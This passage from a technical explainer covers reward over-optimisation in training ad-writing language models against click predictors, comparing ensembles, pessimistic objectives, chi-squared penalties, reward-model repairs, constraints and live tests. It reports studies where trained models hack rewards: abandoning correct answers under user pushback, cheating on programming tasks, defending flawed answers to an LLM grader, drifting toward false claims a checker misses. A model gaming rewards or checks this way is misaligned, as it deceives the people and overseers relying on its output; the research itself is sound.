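Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The conservative objectives reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which significantly reduced final performance. When the generator was trained on the ensemble's mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5, so the generator was moving towards texts on which the members disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only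 about 20%.

These results are impressive, but the conditions suited ensembles. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the wrong labels had no pattern that all five members could learn. Errors in click logs often follow a pattern. In Loghmani's university forum data, for example, the better-scoring answers began with "Happy Monday!", and every ensemble member would be trained on that same pattern.

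Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

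The members of an ensemble can differ in pretraining or only in fine-tuning, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better. With the largest models and averaging the members' scores, best-of-64 summaries beat the original generator's summaries in 90% of cases when the members differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model judged the summaries.

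Ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning share errors because they start with the same internal features. Pretraining determines which texts have similar features, and fine-tuning mostly determines how much weight each feature gets. If a misleading ad and an honest one have similar features after pretraining, every member is likely to confuse them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining all overrated the answers that one of them scored highest, while models with different pretraining gave those answers significantly lower scores.

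Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some forms of reward hacking. In a task that rewarded helpful answers, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the generated answers were lists. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In every case, the ensemble's individual members led to the same behavior. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad texts in the training data, but far from that data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

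The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. As a judge, a general language model that had never seen the reward data found more cases of declining quality than the larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Meta's method of monitoring AdLlama with a second click predictor has the same weakness as that reward model if the two predictors share pretraining as well as a source of data.

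Ensembles that need less compute tend to have less varied members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one language model with three output layers, so scoring a text takes little more compute than with a single predictor, and reports less over-optimisation than with standard PPO. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one model. Scoring then takes the same compute as with a single predictor, but it no longer produces separate scores, so the company can't deduct anything for the spread between them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this work, too, covers only members with the same pretraining.

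### Independent and shared errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains this mixed record. It analyses a generator trained to the KL-penalised optimum on the mean of $n$ predictors, which are drawn independently from the same training process. As $n$ grows, the result approaches what training on the average of all predictors that process could produce would give, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This limit is the best possible result for the chosen $\beta$ if that average is unbiased. Adding predictors does not remove a bias they all share, however, so the generator ends up with that bias too.

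The 16 ads for the shoe shop illustrate the difference. Their true click rates had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the predictor's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the true gain in click rate, in percentage points, from choosing the ad with the highest mean score.

| Members | All errors independent | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
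| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With shared errors, five members already bring most of the possible benefit.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the KL penalty falls. In the worst case, the gap includes a factor of $\exp(2r_{\max}/\beta)/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible score. With scores of up to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is nearly 5 billion. The theorem therefore explains why ensembles help, but a company can't use it to decide how many members its ensemble needs.

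Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but a recent comparison suggests the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a chatbot gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PPO against a single reward model raised the rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Training on the mean of an ensemble instead gave a rate of 49.8%, removing about half of the increase. The helpfulness score was also lower, at 66.9 compared with 79.2 for the single reward model, so using the ensemble lost part of the helpfulness gained in training.

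### Pessimism and data coverage

A single predictor can also give conservative scores if the company knows how uncertain its estimates are. Suppose the shoe shop's plain ad has a click rate of 2.0% over 20,000 impressions and a new ad has 2.3% over 1,000. The 95% confidence interval starts at 1.8% for the plain ad and 1.4% for the new one, so choosing by the lower bound favours the plain ad. A pessimistic reward model applies the same principle to text that has never run. Among the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, training uses one that gives a low score to the generator being considered.

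Pessimism has a theoretical advantage when the data cover only some kinds of text. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023), who showed that a generator trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. That result holds for simple linear models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extended the idea to language models. Their guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how common a generator's texts are under the reference model:

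$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

An unchanged generator has a coefficient of 1. If training raises the share of ads that promise free delivery from 1% to 60%, the coefficient is $0.6^2/0.01+0.4^2/0.99$, or about 36.

Huang and colleagues proved that, with $n$ comparisons, their method falls short of any chosen generator $\pi$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C(\pi)/n}$, provided the penalty strength suits that generator. The company therefore needs about 36 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee against the free-delivery generator as against the unchanged one. The amount of data ordinary DPO needs depends on the worst-covered generator that training could produce, even if the one the company wants is well covered.

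The condition is that the compared texts come from the reference model. Meta's click data don't meet it, because people wrote all the ads in its training pairs. Alibaba's data come closer, since each pair in its first experiment included a generated title. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the optimum. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

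### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang and colleagues get this guarantee by changing the penalty. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, so it grows slowly when a rare text becomes common. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and equals $(C-1)/2$ in their definition. For the free-delivery generator, the KL divergence is 2.1 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 18.

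χPO adds the chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. In practice, it is DPO with $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ in the loss replaced by $\pi/\pi_0+\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. At the optimum, a text can be at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as probable as under the reference model, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is $\exp(R/\beta)$. The table uses the earlier example of a reference model that promises free delivery in 1% of ads, with $\beta=0.1$ and a promise that has no effect on clicks.

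| Amount by which the predictor overrates the promise | Share of ads with the promise, KL penalty | Share of ads with the promise, KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4.4% |
| 1.0 | 99.6% | 8.7% |

Doubling the error roughly doubles the promise's share of the output under the combined penalty, while under the KL penalty the promise comes to dominate the output. A lower $\beta$ would increase the promise's share in both cases, but Huang and colleagues give an example in which no value of $\beta$ makes DPO perform comparably to the method with the combined penalty, because every value is either too weak to prevent over-optimisation or too strict to allow much improvement.

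*Correlated Proxies* reaches the same recommendation from another direction. It starts from the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true reward on the reference model's own texts. For a generator that writes one text per request, with the true gain $G$ and the predicted gain $\hat G$ each in standard deviations, the bound is

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}\Big).$$

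This follows from splitting the predicted score into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. At a given distance from the reference model, the uncorrelated part can contribute at most the square root to the predicted gain, so any gain beyond that must reflect an increase in the true reward.

For a generator with $C=2$ and a predicted gain of 0.9 standard deviations, the true gain is at least 0.38 if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is only 0.22, which corresponds to picking the better of two ads 57% of the time, the lower bound is −0.34, which doesn't rule out a loss. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the predictor is as weak as Meta's appears to be. To apply it, a company would first have to measure the correlation on generated ads instead of human-written ones.

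*Correlated Proxies* found that chi-squared penalties often gave a higher true reward than KL penalties and depended less on the exact penalty strength. The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. However, both penalties limit good changes as well as bad ones.

### Scoring unfamiliar text lower

Another approach builds the caution into the predictor. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a model that gives low scores to the inputs an optimiser would find. They developed it for designing things like proteins and robots from past experiments, a problem with the same structure as writing ads from a click log. Written for click rates, the loss is

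$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(\hat c(y)-c)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\hat c(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\hat c(y)]\Big),$$

where $c$ is the observed rate. Training alternates between two steps. It first starts from recorded examples and changes them in small steps, 50 in the experiments, to raise the model's current score. It then lowers the scores of the examples found this way, raises those of the recorded examples, and fits the observed results. A larger $\alpha$ means more caution.

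If $\alpha$ is large enough, the model doesn't, on average, overestimate the examples that the search finds. The proof requires the true reward to change smoothly from one example to the next, and the later optimisation to search no further from the data than the training did. Text doesn't fit the smoothness condition well, since adding the word "not" can reverse an ad's meaning. If $\alpha$ is too large, every departure from the recorded examples scores badly and the optimiser stays where it started.

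Across seven design tasks, the method had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for an ensemble's mean and 0.829 for its minimum. Its lead came from the tasks with robots and other designs described by continuous numbers. On the three tasks with DNA, RNA or protein sequences, which are closer to text, it was level with the ensembles on two and slightly behind on the third (0.945, compared with 0.984 and 0.986). The scores also count only the best of 128 designs, which suits a laboratory that can test them all but not an ad system, which needs nearly every text to be acceptable.

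For ads, the generator's latest outputs could replace the examples found by the search. This would directly lower the score of a phrase that the generator had begun to overuse. It would also lower the score of a phrase that the generator had begun to use for good reason, because without new clicks the loss penalizes both in the same way.

### Learning from the log without a predictor

Researchers working with click logs developed a form of pessimism before language models wrote ads. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) use an old system's log to estimate how a new system would have performed. The old system must have chosen at random and recorded the probability $p_i$ of each choice. The estimate weights each recorded click by the new system's probability of showing that text, divided by $p_i$.

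Suppose the old system showed the plain shoe ad 90% of the time, with a click rate of 2%, and the free-delivery ad 10% of the time, with a click rate of 3%. A new system would show each half the time. Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives weights of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ for the plain ad and $0.5/0.1=5$ for the free-delivery ad. The weighted clicks add up to 2.5% of impressions, which matches the average of the two click rates. This estimate doesn't use a model of the wording, so there is no predictor to exploit.

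The difficulty is noise. A text that the old system almost never showed can have an enormous weight, and then a single click on it dominates the estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights at $M$ and subtract a penalty for the remaining variance. With $u_i=1$ for a click, the new system maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\min\left\{M,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\right\}-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\text{Var}}}{n}}.$$

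This amounts to choosing the system with the best lower confidence bound. The cap makes the choice more cautious. With $M=2$, it lowers the estimate for the new shoe-ad system from 2.5% to 1.6%. The guarantee holds for texts that the old system had some chance of showing. If the old system never showed a certain kind of text, even an unlimited log can lead to a poor choice.

Jeunen and Goethals (2021) applied a different pessimistic method to recommendations. They fitted a model of click probability and ranked items by a lower bound on its estimate, which counteracts the optimizer's curse. A recommender chooses from a fixed catalogue, so it can collect many impressions of most items, whereas a text generator rarely writes the same long text twice.

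The weights become unusable for long free text because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the old generator chose evenly between two options at every word, and the new one prefers one of them 65% of the time. The average squared weight is $(0.65^2+0.35^2)/0.5$, or 1.09, for one word and $1.09^n$ for a text of $n$ words. Dividing the number of recorded impressions by this average gives roughly the number of direct impressions of the new generator's texts that would be as informative as the log.

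| Words in the text | Average squared weight | Value of 1 million recorded impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 178,000 |
| 50 | 74 | 13,400 |
| 100 | 5,529 | 181 |
| 200 | 31 million | less than 1 |

The change is not extreme, with a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats at 100 words. Capping the weights doesn't fix the estimate. Texts typical of the new generator have weights of around 100 at that length, so a cap of 10 would count their clicks at about a tenth of their full weight. Meta's training ads ran from 100 to 1,000 characters, or about 20 to 200 words.

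Importance weights can't be computed for a log of human-written ads, because they require dividing by $p_i$, and nobody knows the probability that a copywriter would have chosen a particular wording. They are still useful for choosing between a few finished texts, such as the five versions that a Facebook advertiser can run, if the platform records how it chose among them.

### Repairs to the reward model

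Several methods published in 2026 try to correct the predictor itself. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address reward models that give different scores to equally good texts. For example, when scoring answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave a player who had won nothing −18.8, slightly more than Farah. Their method scores each text several times with random parts of the network switched off, estimates the noise from the variation in scores, and gives the same reward to texts with nearly equal scores.

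Grouping reward scores should suit GRPO, which exaggerates small differences in reward. If all the ads for a product fall in the same group and get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from them. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, grouped scores were never significantly worse than raw scores and were often much better.

This probably doesn't carry over to clicks. The theory assumes that texts fall into a few levels of quality, with gaps larger than the noise. Click rates vary continuously, and a real difference between 3.0% and 3.2% is well within the noise of most predictors. Grouping the two texts would remove a weak but useful signal that a generator can otherwise accumulate over millions of samples. The method also wouldn't catch the false promise at 8%, because it would be in the top group. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this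 uncertainty estimate may miss errors far from the training data, just as ensembles do.

Beigi and colleagues go looking for the errors. They train one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise suspicious texts from the reward model's internal features. The Hacker's reward falls when the Auditor detects it, so both improve. The finished Auditor then helps to train the real generator, whose reward becomes

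$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the estimated probability that the text earned its score honestly and $\gamma$ sets the strictness. With $\gamma=1$, an ad that scores 8 and has a 20% chance of being genuine gets 1.6. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because it moves a negative score up towards zero.

The Auditor reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers to 36.4% on the test where the ensemble left it at 49.8%. This was close to the 34.1% before training, and helpfulness stayed at 78.6. On programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating, the cheating rate was 56.9% with PPO, 40.6% with the ensemble and 18.4% with the Auditor. The Auditor did much better than the ensemble, but it learns what genuine text looks like from preferred answers that the researchers checked against the task's ground truth. In a click log, the preferred ads are those that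 won clicks, including misleading ones, so someone would have to check the examples for truth before the Auditor could learn to detect false promises.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repairs known faults in a reward model without retraining it. The last step in many reward models is a weighted sum of internal features, $r=w\cdot h$, where $w$ is the weights. HARVE collects pairs in which the model scored a flawed answer above a good one, averages the difference between their features for each type of flaw, and removes the resulting directions from $w$. Liu and colleagues built 1,203 test pairs covering 13 types of flaw, such as fake authority and missing caveats. Across eight reward models, the edit raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points on the flaws it targeted, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other flaws, three of the eight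 models got worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

An advertiser could easily build such pairs by adding a false delivery promise to honest ads. If the removed direction represents promises that the landing page contradicts, the edit does what the advertiser wants. But if it represents any mention of free delivery, ads for shops that really offer it no longer score higher for saying so. The figures also cover only how the edited models rank fixed pairs. Training a generator against an edited model would still push it toward whatever text that model overrates.

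Companies with click data may already have a simpler fix. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry loss ignores the size of each preference, so a reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly and still be far from the true reward. They suggest including the size of the preference, which the binomial loss already does.

### What caution costs

Suppose text B, with scores of 3.0%, 6.5% and 7.0%, is an honest ad with an unusual offer, such as free new soles for ten years. Its real click rate is 5.5%. Ranking by the minimum score or by the mean minus one standard deviation still selects text A, whose real click rate is 4.0%. Over 100,000 impressions, the shop gets 1,500 fewer clicks because of this caution, and people who wanted the good offer don't see it.

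A false promise of free delivery does not incur the penalty for unfamiliar text. Advertisers have offered free delivery so often that the log covers the phrase well, every predictor has been trained on it, and it is probably common in the reference model's output too. Pessimism, chi-squared penalties and conservative training all favour familiar text, whether or not it is true, so a generator trained with them will tend to write ads like those already in use.

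The loss also perpetuates itself, because if the shop never runs text B, the log never records its clicks, and the next predictor's estimate for it will be just as uncertain. Yet just 2,000 impressions would resolve the uncertainty, since a click rate of 3.0% would bring about 60 clicks and one of 6.5% about 130, a difference far too large to be chance.

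## Quality constraints, stopping rules and live experiments

Testing an ad on 2,000 people can show whether it attracts clicks, but not whether it is true. A company that wants truthful ads has to make truthfulness a separate part of the training objective. It can add a truthfulness score to the reward, or set a minimum score that no predicted gain can outweigh.

### Weighted sums and constraints

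Suppose a checker compares each shoe ad with the landing page and gives it a truthfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. One possible reward is the weighted sum $r+\lambda h$, where $r$ is the predicted number of purchases per 1,000 impressions. The table uses made-up scores to compare this reward at $\lambda=1$ with requiring $h$ to be at least 0.9.

| Text | Predicted purchases | Truthfulness | Weighted sum | Meets the minimum |
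|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.95 | Yes |
| False promise of free delivery | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.60 | No |
| False promise of free delivery and half price | 3.0 | 0.10 | 3.10 | No |

With the weighted sum, the plain text scores higher than the first false text but lower than the second. A false claim lowers the reward by 0.85 points, but the second false text has a predicted gain of 2. A higher weight would stop this text but not one with an even larger predicted gain, and training searches for such texts. The minimum excludes both false texts regardless of their predicted sales. Microsoft's reward for Bing ads and Meta's reward for its chatbot were weighted sums.

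Researchers usually apply the constraint to the generator's average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)]\ge\theta.$$

The Lagrangian form turns this into a reward with an adjustable weight $\mu$, called the multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)]-\theta\big).$$

Training alternates between updating the generator with the reward $r+\mu h$ and adjusting $\mu$, which is raised if average truthfulness is below $\theta$ and lowered if it is above. For the shoe shop, $\mu$ would rise to about 2.35, where the second false text loses its advantage. If $\mu$ stays fixed, the method is a weighted sum again. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed multipliers and acknowledges that it therefore doesn't solve the constrained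 problem.

A constraint on the average score still permits some false ads. If the plain text scores 0.95 and the false one 0.10, the generator can write the false text 5.9% of the time and keep its average at 0.9. Its reward is highest when it shows the false text to the readers for whom that text most increases predicted sales, and these may be the readers who are easiest to mislead.

To prevent this, the company has to apply the minimum to every text. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) does this for chatbots. Each reply passes or fails checks on format, length and diversity, and the reward is the lowest of the three results, so failing any check gives a reward of zero. An ad system could use the predicted click score as the reward only for texts that pass a truth check. In the earlier GRPO example, four shoe ads scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and the last had an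 advantage of +1.70. If that ad is false and its reward drops to zero, its advantage becomes −1.34.

This works only if zero is below the score of every acceptable ad, which pairwise predictors don't guarantee because their scores can be negative. If all four ads fail, they all get zero and the generator learns nothing from them. Training makes false ads rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so the company still needs to run the check on each ad before showing it.

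### Constraints as a way to stop in time

Constraints can also limit how far training pushes an imperfect reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the words of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human judgement.

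The researchers first trained the model on each reward alone. Quality rose and then fell, and they called the reward value where quality peaked the "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. They then trained new models to reach that pair while staying as close as possible to the original model. In the version that did best at the end of training, the multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot its target.

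This version beat ordinary PPO with a fixed weighted sum when each method had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. A version that maximised the rewards but capped them at the proxy points also did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

For an ad generator, the proxy point would be the predicted click rate beyond which actual clicks stop rising. The company can't find it without some true results, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need such results. They could reduce the effort by searching for the proxy points within a single run, but the experiment had only two rewards and a narrow range of plausible values. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method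 to a learned reward model and also used a gold model to find the proxy point.

### When the checker is also a model

A truthfulness score usually comes from another language model, and training can exploit that model's errors too. Suppose 1% of the reference model's ads falsely promise free delivery and the checker catches 95% of them. About 1 ad in 2,000 then makes the false promise and passes the check. If the click predictor overrates the promise by 0.5, training with $\beta=0.1$ raises that share to about 7%, and with $\beta=0.05$ to 92%. The 95% catch rate applies to the reference model's false ads, but training shifts the mix towards wordings the checker misses.

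*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a task with this weakness. A model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list every possible flaw in its answer. A second language model read the whole response and graded the chain. Admitting a flaw could lower the grade, so the first model had a reason to defend bad links, for example by insisting that "nowhere in" is a valid phrase.

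Their remedy was to optimise the model's written instructions instead of its weights. Across three tasks, instructions that led to frequent reward hacking often described the trick openly. Removing those passages reduced the hacking and raised the true reward. An advertiser could likewise read its ad writer's instructions and delete a line that recommended mentioning free delivery for every shop. However, the researchers chose tricks simple enough to need no reasoning, and they told the language model editing the instructions which trick to remove. A reviewer would find it harder to spot a trick that nobody had anticipated.

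### Headlines with less click-bait

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that click-bait is an exaggerated form of legitimate techniques. A headline can leave out a detail to arouse interest, for example, or hide the main fact to force a click. Their system adjusts a language model's choice of each word while it writes:

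$$\log p(w\mid \text{text so far}) = \log p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid \text{text so far})+\lambda_{+}S_{\text{engage}}-\lambda_{-}S_{\text{bait}}+\text{constant}.$$

One scoring model estimates how strongly the text, including the candidate word $w$, uses the desired techniques. Another estimates the probability that the headline will be click-bait. The researchers used Reuters headlines as neutral training examples and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one using up to three click-bait tactics. They trained both models on every opening fragment of each headline because the models have to score unfinished text.

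The click-bait scorer separated neutral from click-bait headlines with an AUC above 0.99 on new examples. However, Reuters wrote all the neutral headlines and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the click-bait, so the scorer could do this well just by recognising the writer. The early system for sensational Chinese headlines probably had the same weakness.

The published examples show mixed results from the click-bait penalty. Without the penalty, the headline "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" became "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" With it, the headline became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The second rewrite is arguably worse because it drops the amount and hints at a scandal.

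The penalty is another weighted sum, and it is fairly weak. If one word raises the click-bait score from 0 to 1 and another leaves it at 0, the penalty at the weight used in the examples reduces the odds of choosing the first word over the second to 37% of their original value. The paper reports no human ratings or live clicks, so it is unknown whether the controlled headlines attract more readers or mislead fewer.

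### When to stop training

Since the predicted score keeps rising after the true result starts to fall, the company needs other evidence to decide when to stop training. One option is a second predictor that the generator never trains against. Meta used one to choose AdLlama's checkpoint.

A second predictor helps more when its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example of 16 shoe ads, the chosen ad had a predicted gain of 0.79 percentage points and a true gain of 0.16. A second predictor with independent errors would, on average, predict the true gain of 0.16. If the two predictors shared half of their error variance, the second would predict 0.47, about three times the true gain.

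Training the second predictor on another part of the same log makes only some of its errors independent of the first predictor's. The table shows which problems each check is likely to reveal.

| Problem | Predictor trained on another part of the log | Randomised test of the generated ads | People comparing ads with landing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase won by luck in a few small tests | Yes | Yes | No |
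| The platform showed some wordings to frequent clickers | No | Yes | No |
| The text is unlike anything in the log | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| A false promise wins real clicks | No | No | Yes |

As with ensembles, it also helps if the two predictors have different pretraining.

A second option is to collect fresh human ratings at set intervals during training and stop when they decline. Moskovitz and colleagues describe this approach as simple but expensive. Detecting a fall in a generator's win rate from 55% to 50% takes about 1,560 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints. People are also poor at judging which text will get more clicks. When Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng asked people to pick the catchier of two headlines with clearly different click rates, the 4,571 answers were about as accurate as guessing.

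Reviewers are more useful for finding repetition, irrelevance and false claims, but small samples can miss many of these problems. If reviewers find no false claim in 300 randomly chosen ads, the true rate could still be about 1%.

A limit on KL divergence takes almost no effort to apply. Many training systems enforce it with a separate multiplier, which rises when the generator moves too far and falls when it comes back. But with a limit of 1 nat, false delivery promises could still grow from 1% to 36% of the shoe shop's ads if nothing else about the ads changed. A KL limit is therefore better as a backstop, perhaps together with an ensemble, than as the main evidence that the ads are still good.

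### Learning from live results

Testing generated ads on real readers shows when to stop, and the company can also add the results to the predictor's training data. These results are especially useful because they cover the texts that the generator has started to write. Suppose the predictor gives ads that mention free delivery a CTR of 3%, but the actual rate is 2%. One such ad with 200 impressions gets about four clicks instead of six, which could easily be chance. A hundred such ads get about 400 clicks instead of 600, which is more than enough evidence to correct the predictor's estimate.

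Alibaba's system for product titles trains on live results directly, using pairs in which a generated title beat the human-written one. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, the DPO loss for each pair has the weight

$$w=2.5\times\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\times\text{confidence},$$

where $\Delta$ is the title's gain in CTR and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gain of any title for the same product. Confidence is 1 if the title also won in a second, identical test and 0.5 otherwise. The researchers collected this data by showing a million generated titles for 200,000 products to 5% of the platform's traffic for two weeks.

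Plain DPO raised CTR by 3.48%, and weighting by confidence alone increased that only to 3.79%, so most of the improvement over plain DPO came from weighting by the size of the gain. Imitating the best title for each product raised CTR by 0.92%. Before training on live results, the candidate titles lowered CTR by 0.46%, and the feedback turned that loss into a 1.11% rise in full deployment.

The weights don't fully correct for luck. A title whose 0.4-point gain disappears in the repeat test gets a weight of 1.25, while one whose 0.1-point gain repeats gets only 0.625. When two titles are equally good, the one that wins the first test wins the repeat about half the time, so many lucky wins keep their full weight. Every pair has a generated title as the winner, so the model never learns from generated titles that failed, though these may be the most informative results for correcting errors.

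### Combining predictions with adaptive tests

LOLA, the system designed by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, starts a test with predictions and corrects them with real clicks. It is a bandit algorithm, a type of method that shows the better texts to more readers while a test is still running. A common bandit algorithm shows the text with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its observed CTR plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance is large for new texts, so they get shown too.

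LOLA treats each prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier impressions. A predicted CTR of 3% counts as 30 clicks. For a text with $k$ real clicks in $n$ impressions and a predicted CTR of $\hat c$, the algorithm calculates two bounds after $t$ impressions in total:

$$U_1=\frac{k}{n}+0.08\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},\qquad U_2=\frac{k+1000\,\hat c}{n+1000}+0.08\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+1000}}.$$

It takes the smaller bound for each text, shows the text whose smaller bound is highest, records whether the reader clicked, and repeats. The researchers chose the values 1,000 and 0.08 by trying several on separate data.

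Using the smaller bound limits the damage from a prediction that is too high. Suppose both of the shoe shop's ads have a true CTR of 2%, but the predicted CTR of the free-delivery ad is 3%. If the plain ad has had 500 impressions, LOLA shows the free-delivery ad until it has had about 1,500, then tries the plain one again. With the second bound alone, LOLA would not try the plain ad again until the free-delivery ad had had about 3,200 impressions.

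The researchers simulated LOLA on Upworthy's headline tests, using each headline's observed CTR as its true rate. They compared it with the predictor alone, with the standard bandit algorithm, and with an A/B test that used 20% of the traffic before switching to the winner. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative.

| Impressions per headline | Than prediction alone | Than the bandit alone | Than the A/B test |
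|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 5.1% |

With little traffic, nearly all of LOLA's advantage comes from the predictions, but real clicks matter more as traffic grows. LOLA therefore suits advertising, where many texts get few impressions.

However, people wrote the headlines in the simulation, and the predictor had trained on similar ones. If a generator were trained against that predictor, a prediction for one of its ads should probably count for much less than 1,000 impressions. LOLA also maximises clicks, so it would find a false but popular ad sooner. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng note that a publisher worried about click-bait could instead use time spent on the article as the reward.

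### The feedback loop

Once the generator writes most of a platform's ads, it determines most of the predictor's next training set. If the predictor overrates a phrase, the generator uses it often, and readers' responses provide data that can correct the mistake. If the predictor underrates a phrase, the generator avoids it and no new data arrive. Retraining therefore tends to fix overestimates and preserve underestimates. Overestimates can also persist if the delivery system shows these phrases mainly to frequent clickers.

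The data also becomes less varied. A predictor trained on 10,000 versions of one style may rank them very well but become worse at predicting how readers respond to anything else.

Random exploration keeps texts other than the platform's usual ads in the data. The platform could reserve 5% of impressions for texts chosen at random from those that pass the truth check, including human-written ads and ads with low predicted scores. It should record the probability of each choice, since methods that learn from logs need it. If these texts get 10% fewer clicks than the usual ones, the platform loses 0.5% of all clicks. That loss is nearly half as large as Alibaba's gain at full traffic, but exploration provides data that the platform can't get from its usual ads.

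### When offline scores can replace a live test

Live tests are slow, so companies would like to skip some of them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives two conditions under which simulated readers can replace real ones. The first, surrogacy, is that the simulated response captures everything about the change in wording that affects real readers. The second, comparability, is that simulated and real responses are related in the same way for the new texts as for the old ones. If both hold, simulated click rates are useful even when their level and scale are wrong, because a company can calibrate them against past human data.

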